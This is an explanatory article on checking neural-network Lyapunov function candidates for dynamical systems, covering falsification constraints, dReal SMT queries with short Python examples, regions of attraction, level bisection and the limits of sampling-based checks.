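# Checking learned Lyapunov functions with falsification constraints and the dReal solver

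## Lyapunov functions, neural candidates and SMT solvers

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a dynamical system. If that number satisfies two inequalities throughout a region, the system is certain to settle at a chosen resting point. Aleksandr Lyapunov published the method in 1892, and control engineers still use it to show that a robot or an aircraft returns to rest after a disturbance. Researchers have recently begun to train neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions. Training does not guarantee that the inequalities hold between the sampled states, so a separate program has to check them over the whole region. That program can be an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. dReal is a common choice.

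### Stability and Lyapunov's theorem

A pendulum's state consists of its angle and angular velocity. In general, a state x is a list of n numbers, and a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) gives the direction and speed in which the state moves. The function f is called the vector field. Many systems also have a controller, a rule that uses the state to set, say, a motor torque. Once this rule is fixed, its output depends only on x, so f can include it. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) set up their problem this way in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, and a shift of coordinates puts it at the origin.

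The origin is stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close. More exactly, for every radius R there is a radius r such that a trajectory starting within r of the origin remains within R of it forever. Asymptotic stability adds that trajectories starting near enough also converge to the origin. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable but not asymptotically stable, because after a small push it keeps swinging by a small amount forever. Friction makes it asymptotically stable as well, because the swings die out and the pendulum returns to rest.

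One could settle the matter by solving the differential equation, but nonlinear equations seldom have solutions that anyone can write down. Lyapunov's theorem avoids the need. Let D be a region around the origin and V a continuously differentiable function on D. The origin is asymptotically stable if

V(0) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every x in D other than 0,

∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x in D other than 0.

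The quantity in the last line is the Lie derivative of V along f, the sum of ∂V/∂xᵢ · fᵢ(x) over all coordinates. By the chain rule, it equals the rate at which V changes as the system moves through x. Computing it requires only the gradient of V and the value of f at x.

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes V as a kind of energy store, lowest at the equilibrium and falling along every trajectory near it. The stability proof uses a sphere of radius R around the origin, inside D. V is positive on the sphere, so it has a smallest value m > 0 there. Since V is continuous and zero at the origin, it stays below m on some smaller ball. A trajectory that starts in this ball can never reach the sphere, because V would have to rise to at least m, and it only falls. For convergence, if V levelled off at some positive value, the trajectory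 would stay in a closed region that excludes the origin, where the Lie derivative is at most −k for some k > 0. V would then fall by at least k per unit of time and eventually drop below zero, which is impossible.

Physical energy often falls just short of these conditions. For example, a damped pendulum with angle θ and velocity ω follows dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −sin θ − ω. Its energy is ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ, and the Lie derivative of this energy is −ω². The derivative is zero whenever the pendulum momentarily stops at the end of a swing, so the strict inequality fails even though the pendulum eventually comes to rest. A system may therefore be stable even if a candidate function fails the conditions. A 1961 theorem of LaSalle covers such cases with a weaker inequality and an extra argument.

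### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem guarantees convergence from some neighbourhood of the origin but does not give its size. Convergence from all of D is not guaranteed, because a trajectory can leave D while V is still decreasing, and the inequalities may not hold outside D. The usual remedy is to use a sublevel set, the set of states where V(x) ≤ c for some constant c. If a sublevel set is closed and bounded and lies wholly inside D, a trajectory that starts in it cannot leave, since V would have to rise above c, and so it converges to the origin. Such a sublevel set is a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which every trajectory converges to the equilibrium.

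A small system shows how much depends on the choice of V:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Every trajectory in the plane converges to the origin, but the obvious candidate, V = x₁² + x₂², proves only part of this. Its Lie derivative is −2x₁²(1 − x₂) − 2x₂², which is negative near the origin but equals +10 at the state (3, 2). The derivative first reaches zero at a distance of √6.75, about 2.6, from the origin, so this V proves convergence from the disc of radius 2.59 around the origin but not from further out. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) proves convergence from the whole plane with V = log(1 + x₁²) + x₂². If we write s for x₁²/(1 + x₁²), a number between 0 and 1, the Lie derivative becomes −2(s − s·x₂ + x₂²), and the bracket is positive everywhere except at the origin. This V also grows without bound in every direction,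 so its sublevel sets are bounded and together cover the plane.

### Why train a network

There is no general rule for getting from those two equations to a logarithm. Converse theorems from the twentieth century prove that large classes of stable systems have a Lyapunov function, but they give little help in finding one. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) describe the general problem as still open some 130 years after Lyapunov, with systematic derivations only in special cases.

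The best-developed automatic method searches for a polynomial Lyapunov function V. Deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere is NP-hard even at degree four, so the method requires both V and the negative of its Lie derivative to be sums of squares of polynomials, a stronger condition that is easier to test. For a fixed degree, the search for such a V is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The method can fail to find a Lyapunov function even when a polynomial one of the chosen degree exists. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) constructs a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree but no sum-of-squares one of the same degree.

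Some systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. The standard example is the two-dimensional system above, due to Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo. No polynomial of any degree works for it on the whole plane, because trajectories can travel very far out before they come back. A trajectory starting at (5, 10) reaches (e⁸, 2), with x₁ near 2,981, after about 1.6 units of time. In general, a trajectory starting at (k, 2k) passes through (e^(2(k−1)), 2), and V must be smaller at this later point than at the start. If V is a polynomial, its value at the start grows only polynomially in k while its value at the later point grows exponentially, so the requirement fails for large k.

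Chang and colleagues cite results of this kind as a motive for using networks, but the motive is weaker than it looks. The difficulty in this example arises far from the origin, and *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) points out that the same system has a quadratic Lyapunov function locally. Ahmadi and Parrilo also report Peet's theorem that polynomial systems converging exponentially fast near the equilibrium have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded closed regions, and neural candidates are usually checked on bounded regions.

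Some obstacles to finding polynomial Lyapunov functions also apply to neural networks. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2026) presents a stable cubic system in the plane that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, even close to the origin, which disproves a conjecture of Ahmadi and Parrilo. The paper's theorem, with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant, excludes all real-analytic functions, which are those that equal their Taylor series around each point. A network built from tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, is real-analytic, so no such network can meet the strict Lyapunov conditions all the way in to the origin of that system. The fairly simple function (x² + y²)·exp(−10xy/(x² + y²)) does meet them.

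The better argument for neural networks is practical. Sum-of-squares methods need polynomial dynamics, so a robot's equations must first be approximated if they contain sines. The semidefinite programs are also prone to numerical problems, and Alfarano and colleagues report that the tools fail beyond a few variables. A network can be trained by gradient descent on the dynamics f without approximating them.

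Chang and colleagues use a feedforward tanh network that takes the state as input and outputs the single number V(x). They avoid the more common ReLU units, which are flat below zero and linear above it, because V would then have kinks where its Lie derivative does not exist. Training minimises a loss that they call the empirical Lyapunov risk. For N sampled states x₁, …, x_N (here whole states, not coordinates) it is

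(1/N) · Σᵢ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)².

The max terms are zero at a sample where V is positive and falling, and otherwise grow with the size of the violation. The final term pulls V(0) towards zero. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights and, in their method, the controller's parameters at the same time.

Suppose the samples for the earlier system are (0.5, 0.5) and (3, 2), and V is x₁² + x₂². The state (0.5, 0.5) contributes nothing and (3, 2) contributes 10, so the risk is 5. Replacing (3, 2) with a second state near the origin lowers the risk to zero, although V hasn't changed. Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does the function that is zero everywhere, which doesn't prove stability.

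Training therefore produces only a candidate, a proposed Lyapunov function that nobody has yet checked. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) shows one partway through training on this same system, over the square from −10 to 10 in each coordinate. (It does use ReLU units, with a generalised derivative to handle the kinks.) The network's eight neurons divide the square into sixteen pieces, and the candidate violates the Lyapunov conditions in ten of them.

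### What an SMT solver does

Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define the SMT problem as deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable with respect to some background theory. Here the theory is arithmetic on real numbers. The solver takes equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values of the variables that make the whole formula true.

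Many solvers divide the work between two components. A SAT solver handles the logic and treats each inequality as a bare statement that may be true or false. A theory solver handles the numbers. Given the formula

x ≥ 1 and (x ≤ 0 or x² ≥ 5),

the SAT solver might begin by making x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0 both true, which is fine as far as the logic goes. The theory solver finds that no number fits and reports the conflict. The SAT solver then tries x ≥ 1 with x² ≥ 5, the theory solver finds x = 3, and the answer is "sat", with 3 as the witness. Change the last inequality to x² ≤ 0.5 and both options fail, so the answer is "unsat": no value of x satisfies the formula.

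A Lyapunov condition makes a claim about every state in a region, while a solver searches for a single state. Since a claim holds for all x exactly when no x makes it false, the solver can check the condition by searching for a state that violates it. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes each condition as "for all z, P(z) implies Q(z)", where P might say that z lies in the region and Q that V is decreasing there. The solver receives the negation, "there exists a z with P(z) and not Q(z)". An unsat answer proves the condition for every state in the region, and a sat answer comes with a state at which it fails.

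The quadratic V = x₁² + x₂² from before shows both outcomes. If the query asks for a nonzero state within distance 2.5 of the origin where the Lie derivative of V is zero or more, the correct answer is unsat. If the search is widened to the square from −4 to 4 in each coordinate, (3, 2) is a solution.

### Beyond polynomials

That query contains only polynomials, so an algorithm can in principle answer it exactly. Tarski proved that real arithmetic with addition, multiplication and order is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can take any formula of this kind and correctly answer true or false in finite time. Large formulas can still take impractically long.

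Adding sine makes real arithmetic undecidable. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas with sine can express equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm solves all of those. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) cite the corresponding undecidability result for real arithmetic with sine, the exponential function and the constants π and log 2 in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*.

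Tanh is a ratio of exponentials, and Tarski's question of whether real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable has been open since the 1950s. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding verification questions about networks with sigmoid and tanh units is equivalent to Tarski's problem, so an algorithm for either would yield one for the other. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists the problem's status as unknown. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true, and *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof of this result.

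Neural candidates run into both difficulties, since the network introduces tanh and the dynamics of rotating systems introduce sine and cosine. For example, Cao and colleagues studied a safety certificate closely related to a Lyapunov function, and one condition they needed to prove contained a cosine. The solvers Z3 and Yices do not support cosine. dReal does, but it needs finite bounds on every variable, and the problem covered the whole plane. The remaining solver, cvc5, accepted the query but timed out after 30 seconds. On a bounded region, dReal can handle such formulas because it works with guaranteed numerical bounds instead of exact algebra and allows a small tolerance in its answer.

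## How a violation is written as a falsification constraint

dReal can only search for a bad state once a formula describes what a bad state is. Chang and colleagues call such a formula a falsification constraint. It is true of a state exactly when that state violates a Lyapunov condition, and a state that makes it true is a counterexample. The constraint comes from Lyapunov's theorem by negating it one piece at a time.

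### Negating the theorem

Write L(x) for the Lie derivative ∇V(x) · f(x). Apart from the equation V(0) = 0, which needs its own treatment, the theorem requires that

for every x in D, if x ≠ 0, then V(x) > 0 and L(x) < 0.

As before, the negation asks for one state where the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The "then" part joins two inequalities with "and", so it is false as soon as one of them fails. This gives

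there is an x in D with x ≠ 0 and (V(x) ≤ 0 or L(x) ≥ 0).

Negation turns the strict inequalities into non-strict ones, so a state where V or L is exactly zero counts as a violation. The damped pendulum's energy fails because L is zero whenever ω = 0, which makes every such state except the equilibrium a counterexample.

Chang and colleagues make one change to this formula. They replace x ≠ 0 with a bound on the distance from the origin:

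Φ(x) = (x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε) and (V(x) ≤ 0 or L(x) ≥ 0), with x in a bounded domain D.

The words "there is an x" have disappeared because looking for such an x is what the solver does anyway.

The sum of squares keeps the search away from the origin. The origin must be excluded even in exact arithmetic, because V(0) = 0 satisfies V(x) ≤ 0. Excluding a ball around the origin instead of just that point also avoids numerical problems near the equilibrium. Since ε bounds the squared distance, the ball has radius √ε. For example, ε = 0.01 excludes everything within 0.1 of the origin.

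The bracket describes the violation, and the domain D limits where the solver searches for it. D need not be a box. For example, Chang and colleagues check their inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright, on a disc of radius 6. One can describe this disc by bounding each variable between −6 and 6 and adding the inequality x₁² + x₂² ≤ 36.

The same negation can also be written as an optimisation problem. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) treats discrete-time systems, where the change in V over one step replaces the Lie derivative. The verifier maximises this change over the domain, excluding a small cube around the origin. If the maximum is negative, the decrease condition holds at every remaining state. Otherwise the maximising state is a counterexample, and no other state violates the condition by more. A satisfiability query,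 by contrast, can return any state that makes the formula true, however slight the violation.

### Two queries instead of one

A state satisfies "A and (B or C)" exactly when it satisfies "A and B" or "A and C". The search for a counterexample can therefore run as two separate searches. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, give the solver one query for each condition:

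positivity query: x in D, x ≠ 0, V(x) ≤ 0

decrease query: x in D, x ≠ 0, L(x) ≥ 0

A solution to either query is a counterexample. If both are unsat, the two inequalities hold throughout D except at the origin. (Their networks are polynomial, so an exact solver can handle x ≠ 0 without an excluded ball.)

Abate and colleagues split the formula because solvers handle small queries better than one large formula. The split also allows the two searches to run in parallel and shows which condition failed. The positivity query does not contain f, so it is usually much simpler than the other query, and it is unnecessary if the form of V already guarantees positivity.

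Splitting a condition into separate queries does not work for an "and". In the positivity query for V = x², the state 0.5 satisfies x ≠ 0 and the state 0 satisfies x² ≤ 0, but no single state satisfies both. Each query must therefore include the domain bounds and the condition that excludes the origin.

### A one-dimensional example

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ is simple enough to check by hand. It has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example and notes that trajectories converge to 0 exactly when they start strictly between −1 and 1.

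Take the candidate V = x² on the domain [−0.9, 0.9]. Its derivative is 2x, so the Lie derivative is

L(x) = 2x · (−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴ = −2x²(1 − x²).

This is negative whenever x lies strictly between −1 and 1 and is not zero, so V is a Lyapunov function on the domain. With ε = 0.01, the two queries are

positivity: −0.9 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, x² ≥ 0.01, x² ≤ 0

decrease: −0.9 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, x² ≥ 0.01, −2x² + 2x⁴ ≥ 0

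Both queries are unsat. The constraints in the positivity query directly contradict each other. In the decrease query, L is closest to zero at the edge of the excluded ball, where x = ±0.1 and L = −0.0198, so the decrease condition holds on this domain with a margin of 0.0198.

dReal has a Python package that accepts such formulas almost as they stand:

```python
from dreal import *

x = Variable("x")

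V = x*x
lie = -2*x*x + 2*x*x*x*x

region = And(-0.9 <= x, x <= 0.9, x*x >= 0.01)

print(CheckSatisfiability(And(region, V <= 0), 0.001))
print(CheckSatisfiability(And(region, lie >= 0), 0.001))
```

The number 0.001 is dReal's tolerance δ. The script prints `None` twice, which means unsat in both cases. When dReal finds a solution, it prints a narrow interval for each variable instead of a single value. In the package's demonstration, which has three variables and the same tolerance, each interval is less than 0.001 wide.

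If 0.9 is replaced with 1.2 in the script, the positivity query is still unsat, but the decrease query now has solutions. The Lie derivative is zero at x = 1, which is an equilibrium, and about +0.51 at x = 1.1. The Lie derivative of any function is zero at an equilibrium, so no other candidate could make the decrease query unsat on the wider domain.

### Putting a network into the formula

For a neural candidate, V and L are longer expressions, but the constraint is otherwise the same. Training searches for weights while the sampled states stay fixed. The solver then searches over states, with the trained weights as constants in the formula.

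A tanh network with one hidden layer of h neurons computes

V(x) = c₁·tanh(z₁) + … + c_h·tanh(z_h) + d, where z_j = a_j · x + b_j.

Here a_j is the list of weights from the inputs to neuron j, b_j is that neuron's bias, c_j is its output weight and d is the output bias. The derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z). By the chain rule, neuron j contributes c_j·(1 − tanh²(z_j))·a_j to the gradient of V. Multiplying by f gives the Lie derivative:

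L(x) = c₁·(1 − tanh²(z₁))·(a₁ · f(x)) + … + c_h·(1 − tanh²(z_h))·(a_h · f(x)).

Abate and colleagues use the chain rule to write the gradient of a deep network as a product with two matrices per hidden layer, one containing the layer's weights and the other the slopes of its neurons at the current state. A later layer's slopes depend on the outputs of all earlier layers, so the expression for L soon becomes much longer than the one for V as layers are added.

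Two neurons are enough for the cubic system. Consider the network

V(x) = 1.5232 − tanh(x + 1) + tanh(x − 1).

The ones in the two derivatives cancel, which leaves dV/dx = tanh²(x + 1) − tanh²(x − 1). The Lie derivative is therefore

L(x) = (tanh²(x + 1) − tanh²(x − 1)) · (−x + x³).

For x between 0 and 1, the number x + 1 is further from zero than x − 1, so the first factor is positive while the second is negative. For x between −1 and 0 both signs flip. L is thus negative on both sides of the origin, as it should be. In the script, only the definitions of V and the Lie derivative need to change:

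```python
a = tanh(x + 1)
b = tanh(x - 1)

V = 1.5232 - a + b
lie = (a*a - b*b) * (x*x*x - x)
```

Both queries are again unsat. The margins at the edge of the excluded ball are smaller than before, about 0.0064 for positivity and 0.0126 for the decrease, but still well above the tolerance.

A controller enters through f. Liu and colleagues give an inverted pendulum whose controller applies a torque proportional to the angle x₁ and the angular velocity x₂:

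dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = sin(x₁) − x₂ − (4.4142·x₁ + 2.3163·x₂).

The bracketed term is the controller. Collecting terms reduces the right-hand side of the second equation to sin(x₁) − 4.4142·x₁ − 3.3163·x₂. The Lie derivative is then ∂V/∂x₁ times x₂ plus ∂V/∂x₂ times this expression. Chang and colleagues note that the controller is almost always linear in practice. If the controller is itself a network, its formula goes into f in the same way, so the decrease query contains two networks. The positivity query does not change.

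### The value at the origin

Neither query tests V(0) = 0, because both exclude the origin. This condition is easy to overlook because training usually brings V(0) close to zero, but the theorem is false without it. For the unstable system dx/dt = x, consider the candidate V = 1 − x² on [−0.9, 0.9]. V is at least 0.19 on this domain, and its Lie derivative, −2x · x = −2x², is negative except at the origin. Both queries are therefore unsat even though the system is unstable, and the only condition the candidate fails is V(0) = 0, since V(0) = 1.

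Adding a large enough constant to any candidate V makes the positivity query unsat on a bounded domain without changing its gradient. The positivity condition is therefore informative only when V(0) is fixed at zero.

The test needs no solver because it checks one known state. Yarbrough and colleagues evaluate the network at the origin and return the origin as a counterexample if the result is not zero. Trained biases seldom give exactly zero. In the two-neuron network above, the output bias should be 2·tanh(1) = 1.523188…, and rounding it to 1.5232 leaves V(0) at about 0.00001. Using V(x) − V(0) as the candidate fixes this. The gradient stays the same, so only the positivity query has to run again.

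Abate and colleagues avoid the problem through the design of the network. They give the neurons no biases and choose activation functions that are zero at zero, so an input of zero produces zero in every layer. Their experiments use squaring as the activation. A network with two inputs, two such neurons and output weights of 1 computes

V(x) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² + (w₃x₁ + w₄x₂)².

This is never negative. It is zero only where both brackets are zero, which happens only at the origin unless one bracket is a multiple of the other. It is therefore positive away from the origin if w₁w₄ ≠ w₂w₃.

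Tanh is also zero at zero, but a tanh network without biases cannot be a Lyapunov function. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), every layer changes sign when its input does, so V(−x) = −V(x). If V is positive at one state, it is negative at the opposite one.

The example with which Chang and colleagues illustrate their constraint runs into the same difficulty. It has a single tanh neuron and two state variables:

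V(x) = tanh(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b), dx₁/dt = −x₂², dx₂/dt = sin(x₁).

The falsification constraint is

x₁² + x₂² ≥ ε and (tanh(z) ≤ 0 or (1 − tanh²(z))·(−a₁x₂² + a₂·sin(x₁)) ≥ 0), where z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b.

This candidate fails positivity for any choice of weights. V(0) = tanh(b) is zero only if b is zero, and then V is zero or negative on the whole half of the plane where a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ 0. Subtracting V(0) does not help. Because tanh is increasing, tanh(z) − tanh(b) has the same sign as a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. The decrease condition also fails. On the line x₂ = 0, L has the same sign as a₂·sin(x₁), so L is positive on one side of the origin, or zero along the whole line if a₂ is zero.

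No other candidate could succeed either, because x₁ never increases in this system. If x₁ starts slightly below zero, it can never return to zero, so the origin is not asymptotically stable. The example is useful only for showing the form of the formula. In the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer thought the example did little for the reader and would have preferred an explanation of how the solver works.

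### Networks with kinks

Chang and colleagues rule out ReLU networks because the Lie derivative does not exist at their kinks. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether this matters in practice. It does not have to, provided that the constraint uses a derivative that also exists at a kink. Yarbrough and colleagues use the upper Dini derivative:

D⁺V(x) = limsup of (V(x + h·f(x)) − V(x)) / h, as h shrinks to zero from above.

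The fraction is the average rate at which V changes over a short step in the direction of motion. The limsup is the largest value that this rate keeps approaching as the step shrinks. Where V is smooth, the limsup equals the ordinary Lie derivative.

The function V = |x₁| + |x₂|, which four ReLU neurons can produce, has no gradient at the state (0, 1) because its slope in the x₁ direction changes from −1 to +1 there. Suppose the system moves through this state with f = (1, −2). After a short time h, it is near (h, 1 − 2h), and V has fallen from 1 to about 1 − h. The Dini derivative is therefore −1, so the decrease condition holds at this state.

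ReLU networks also have an advantage. The kinks divide the domain into pieces, and V is linear on each of them, with a constant gradient g. Inside a piece, the decrease query therefore becomes

x in the piece, x outside the excluded neighbourhood, g · f(x) ≥ 0.

In this formula, only the numbers in g and the linear inequalities that describe the piece come from the network. Splitting the domain works for the same reason as splitting the two conditions, since any counterexample in D must lie in some piece. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that a strict decrease inside every piece is enough, without separate queries for the boundaries.

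Positivity is even simpler to check. A linear function on a bounded piece takes its lowest value at a corner, so evaluating V at the corners is enough. For the same reason, V can have its minimum at the origin only if the origin is a corner of some piece. Most of the computation goes into finding all the pieces.

### Keeping trajectories inside the domain

Even when both queries are unsat and V(0) = 0, a trajectory can still leave the domain while V is decreasing. Consider the system

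dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10·x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂

on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, with the candidate V = x₁² + 100·x₂². The Lie derivative is

L(x) = −2x₁² + 20·x₁x₂ − 200·x₂² = −2·((x₁ − 5x₂)² + 75·x₂²).

It is negative everywhere except at the origin, so V passes both checks. At (0.9, 0.9), x₁ grows at a rate of 8.1, and a trajectory starting there leaves the square after about 0.0125 units of time. It moves out as far as x₁ = 3.66 and does not return until about time 3.5. V decreases throughout, and has fallen from 81.8 to 26.8 by the time x₁ peaks.

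This trajectory comes back because the same linear equations hold outside the square, which the check did not establish. The solver would have given the same answers if the real system had a wall at x₁ = 2 or another equilibrium further out.

The remedy is a sublevel set that lies wholly inside the domain, and checking that it does so takes one more constraint. For a chosen level c, the solver looks for a state with

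x on the boundary of D and V(x) ≤ c.

If this query is unsat, the states of D with V(x) ≤ c form a region of attraction. The query covers only the boundary of D, so this result holds even if V falls below c outside D, where the network was not trained.

For the square, "on the boundary" means x₁ = 1, x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1 or x₂ = −1, with the other coordinate between −1 and 1. This is again a disjunction, which splits into four queries. A box in n dimensions needs 2n queries. None of them contains the gradient or f, so they are simpler than the decrease query.

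In the example, the lowest value of V on the boundary is 1, at the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The query is unsat for every c below 1 and sat for every c of 1 or more. The largest sublevel set inside the square is therefore slightly smaller than the ellipse that extends to 1 along the x₁ axis but only 0.1 along the x₂ axis, which covers about 7.9% of the square.

<br>

| Candidate on the square | Decrease condition | Largest sublevel set inside, as a share of the square |
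|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 100·x₂² | holds | 7.9% |
| x₁² + 26·x₂² | holds | 15.4% |
| x₁² + x₂² | fails | none proved |

<br>

The second candidate nearly doubles the proven region for the same system and domain. The round function in the last row would give a region that fills most of the square, but its Lie derivative is positive at points such as (0.9, 0.9). A candidate of the form x₁² + k·x₂² can pass the decrease check only if k is above 25.

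Training can account for the shape of the sublevel sets. Chang and colleagues add a loss term that depends on the difference between a sample's distance from the origin and a multiple of V at that sample. The term controls how quickly V rises with distance, and they use it to obtain larger regions of attraction.

Liu and colleagues go further and check the decrease only where the argument needs it. They begin with a small region of attraction that they have already proved with a quadratic function Q, consisting of the states where Q(x) ≤ q. For the network V they then choose an inner level c₁ and an outer level c₂, and require two things of every x in the domain:

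if c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, then L(x) ≤ −r, for some fixed r > 0;

if V(x) ≤ c₁, then Q(x) ≤ q.

The conditions require L(x) ≤ −r wherever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, and Q(x) ≤ q wherever V(x) ≤ c₁. Negating them gives the solver two constraints, "c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂ and L(x) > −r" and "V(x) ≤ c₁ and Q(x) > q". If both are unsat and the sublevel set V(x) ≤ c₂ does not touch the boundary of the domain, every trajectory that starts in that set reaches V(x) ≤ c₁ in finite time, where Q(x) ≤ q.

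This version has no positivity query. Any state where the network is negative also satisfies V(x) ≤ c₁, so the second constraint requires it to lie in the known region, where the sign of V does not matter. The candidate may also violate the decrease condition in the corners of the domain, as long as V is above c₂ there. A network that fails Chang and colleagues' falsification constraint on the full domain can therefore still be used to prove a large region of attraction.

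### Finding the largest level

A user wants the largest c that passes, but the solver checks only one c at a time. With the inner level held fixed, if one level passes, every smaller level does too, because its sublevel set lies within the larger one. The user can therefore search by bisection, starting with one level that passes and one that fails, testing the level halfway between them, and repeating with the half where the result changes from pass to fail.

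For the cubic system on [−0.9, 0.9], the boundary is the two points ±0.9, where V = x² is 0.81. Starting from 0 and 1, the search finds that 0.5 and 0.75 pass and that 0.875 and 0.8125 fail. After ten steps, it has located the limit to within 0.001. Each step may take several solver calls, and when the decrease condition limits c, each step also includes a new decrease query.

*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searches for levels by bisection, with dReal as the solver. One test uses a ten-dimensional system and a quadratic function equal to half the squared distance from the origin. On a box that extends 1 from the origin in each direction, the function's minimum on the boundary is 0.5, and the search returned 0.49999. On a box that extends 4, the minimum is 8, and the search returned 7.99999.

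For neural candidates, the limit usually comes from the network. The tool trains its networks to approximate the solution of Zubov's equation, a differential equation whose exact solution stays below 1 on the largest region of attraction and reaches 1 at its edge. For the cubic system, V = x² is an exact solution. With an exact solution, the sublevel set for a level just under 1 would cover almost the entire region. A trained network only approximates the solution, so the conditions fail at a lower level.

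The tool was tested on the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a standard two-dimensional example in which a closed orbit surrounds the region of attraction. The highest level that passed was 0.871, and its sublevel set covered 94.8% of the true region. In a stiffer version of the system, with a sharper contrast between fast and slow motion, the search stopped at a level of 0.642, which covered 85.2%. A sum-of-squares polynomial of degree six covered 94.1% of the true region in the original system and 70.9% in the stiffer one.

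A network that passes at a higher level c can still cover a smaller region, because c is measured on each network's own scale. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, trained several networks for the Van der Pol system. One passed at c = 0.84 and covered 87.2% of the region. Another, of the same size but trained partly on simulated trajectories, passed only at c = 0.77 but covered slightly more, 87.5%. Comparing candidates therefore requires the volume of the sublevel set as well as c.

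The search can also work from the outside in. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) studies large systems made of coupled parts, each with its own Lyapunov function and level. The method fixes the outer levels and looks for the lowest inner levels such that every function decreases between its inner and outer level. The inner levels then become the new outer levels, and the procedure repeats until they stop improving. Each round proves that trajectories starting in the set defined by the outer levels reach the set defined by the inner ones. If the final set lies inside a known region of attraction, all trajectories that start in the first set also converge.

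## What checking at sampled states can and cannot show

One can also test a falsification constraint without a solver. It is enough to pick states in the domain, compute V and the Lie derivative L at each, and see whether any of them satisfies the constraint. If one does, the candidate has failed. If none does, it is easy to confuse four different claims:

- None of the N sampled states violates the Lyapunov conditions. This is a fact about those N states only.
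- A gradient search found no violation. This is a fact about one search and the states it started from.
- With high confidence, violations fill at most a small share of the domain. This limits the size of the violating set but not its location.
- No state in the domain violates the conditions, except perhaps inside the excluded ball. The stability argument needs this claim, and an unsat answer from dReal establishes it.

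### The chance of missing a violation

If violating states make up a fraction p of the domain, N independent, uniformly random samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p.

Suppose a candidate violates the conditions only in a disc of radius 0.01 inside the square [−1, 1]². The disc's area is about 0.000314 and the square's is 4, so a uniform sample lands in the disc with probability p of about 0.0000785. With N = 10,000 independent samples, pN is 0.785 and the candidate passes with probability about 0.46. About 59,000 samples would catch the violation 99% of the time, and checking that many still takes little compute.

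The same check is impractical in six dimensions, the number of state variables of a drone moving in a vertical plane. A ball of radius 0.01 fills about 8·10⁻¹⁴ of the cube [−1, 1]⁶. A million samples would hit it with a probability of about 8 in 100 million, and a 99% chance of hitting it would take about 57 trillion samples.

Uniform samples may also fall mostly where the conditions don't need to hold. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart. The region of attraction they found took up less than 1% of the training domain, so more than 99% of uniform samples would have fallen outside it.

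### Searching along the gradient

L usually increases toward a violation, so a search can follow its gradient. The usual method is projected gradient descent, used here to increase L. It starts from random states and, with the network's weights fixed, takes small steps along the gradient of L with respect to the state. If a step takes a state outside the domain, the method moves it back to the nearest point inside.

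The system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ with V = x₁² + x₂² shows how much a gradient search depends on its starting state. L is −2 at both (2, 1) and (1, 1). From (2, 1), two steps of 0.1 times the gradient of L lead to (2, 1.4) and then (2.32, 1.64), where L is about +1.5, so the search finds a violation. From (1, 1), the same rule converges to the origin. L is zero at the origin for every candidate, and when L is negative at all other nearby states, the origin is a local maximum that attracts the search.

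Li and colleagues avoid this trap by maximising

min( L(x), V(x) − c′, c − V(x) )

instead of L alone. The expression is positive only if L is positive and V lies between a low level c′ and the outer level c, so states close to the equilibrium do not count.

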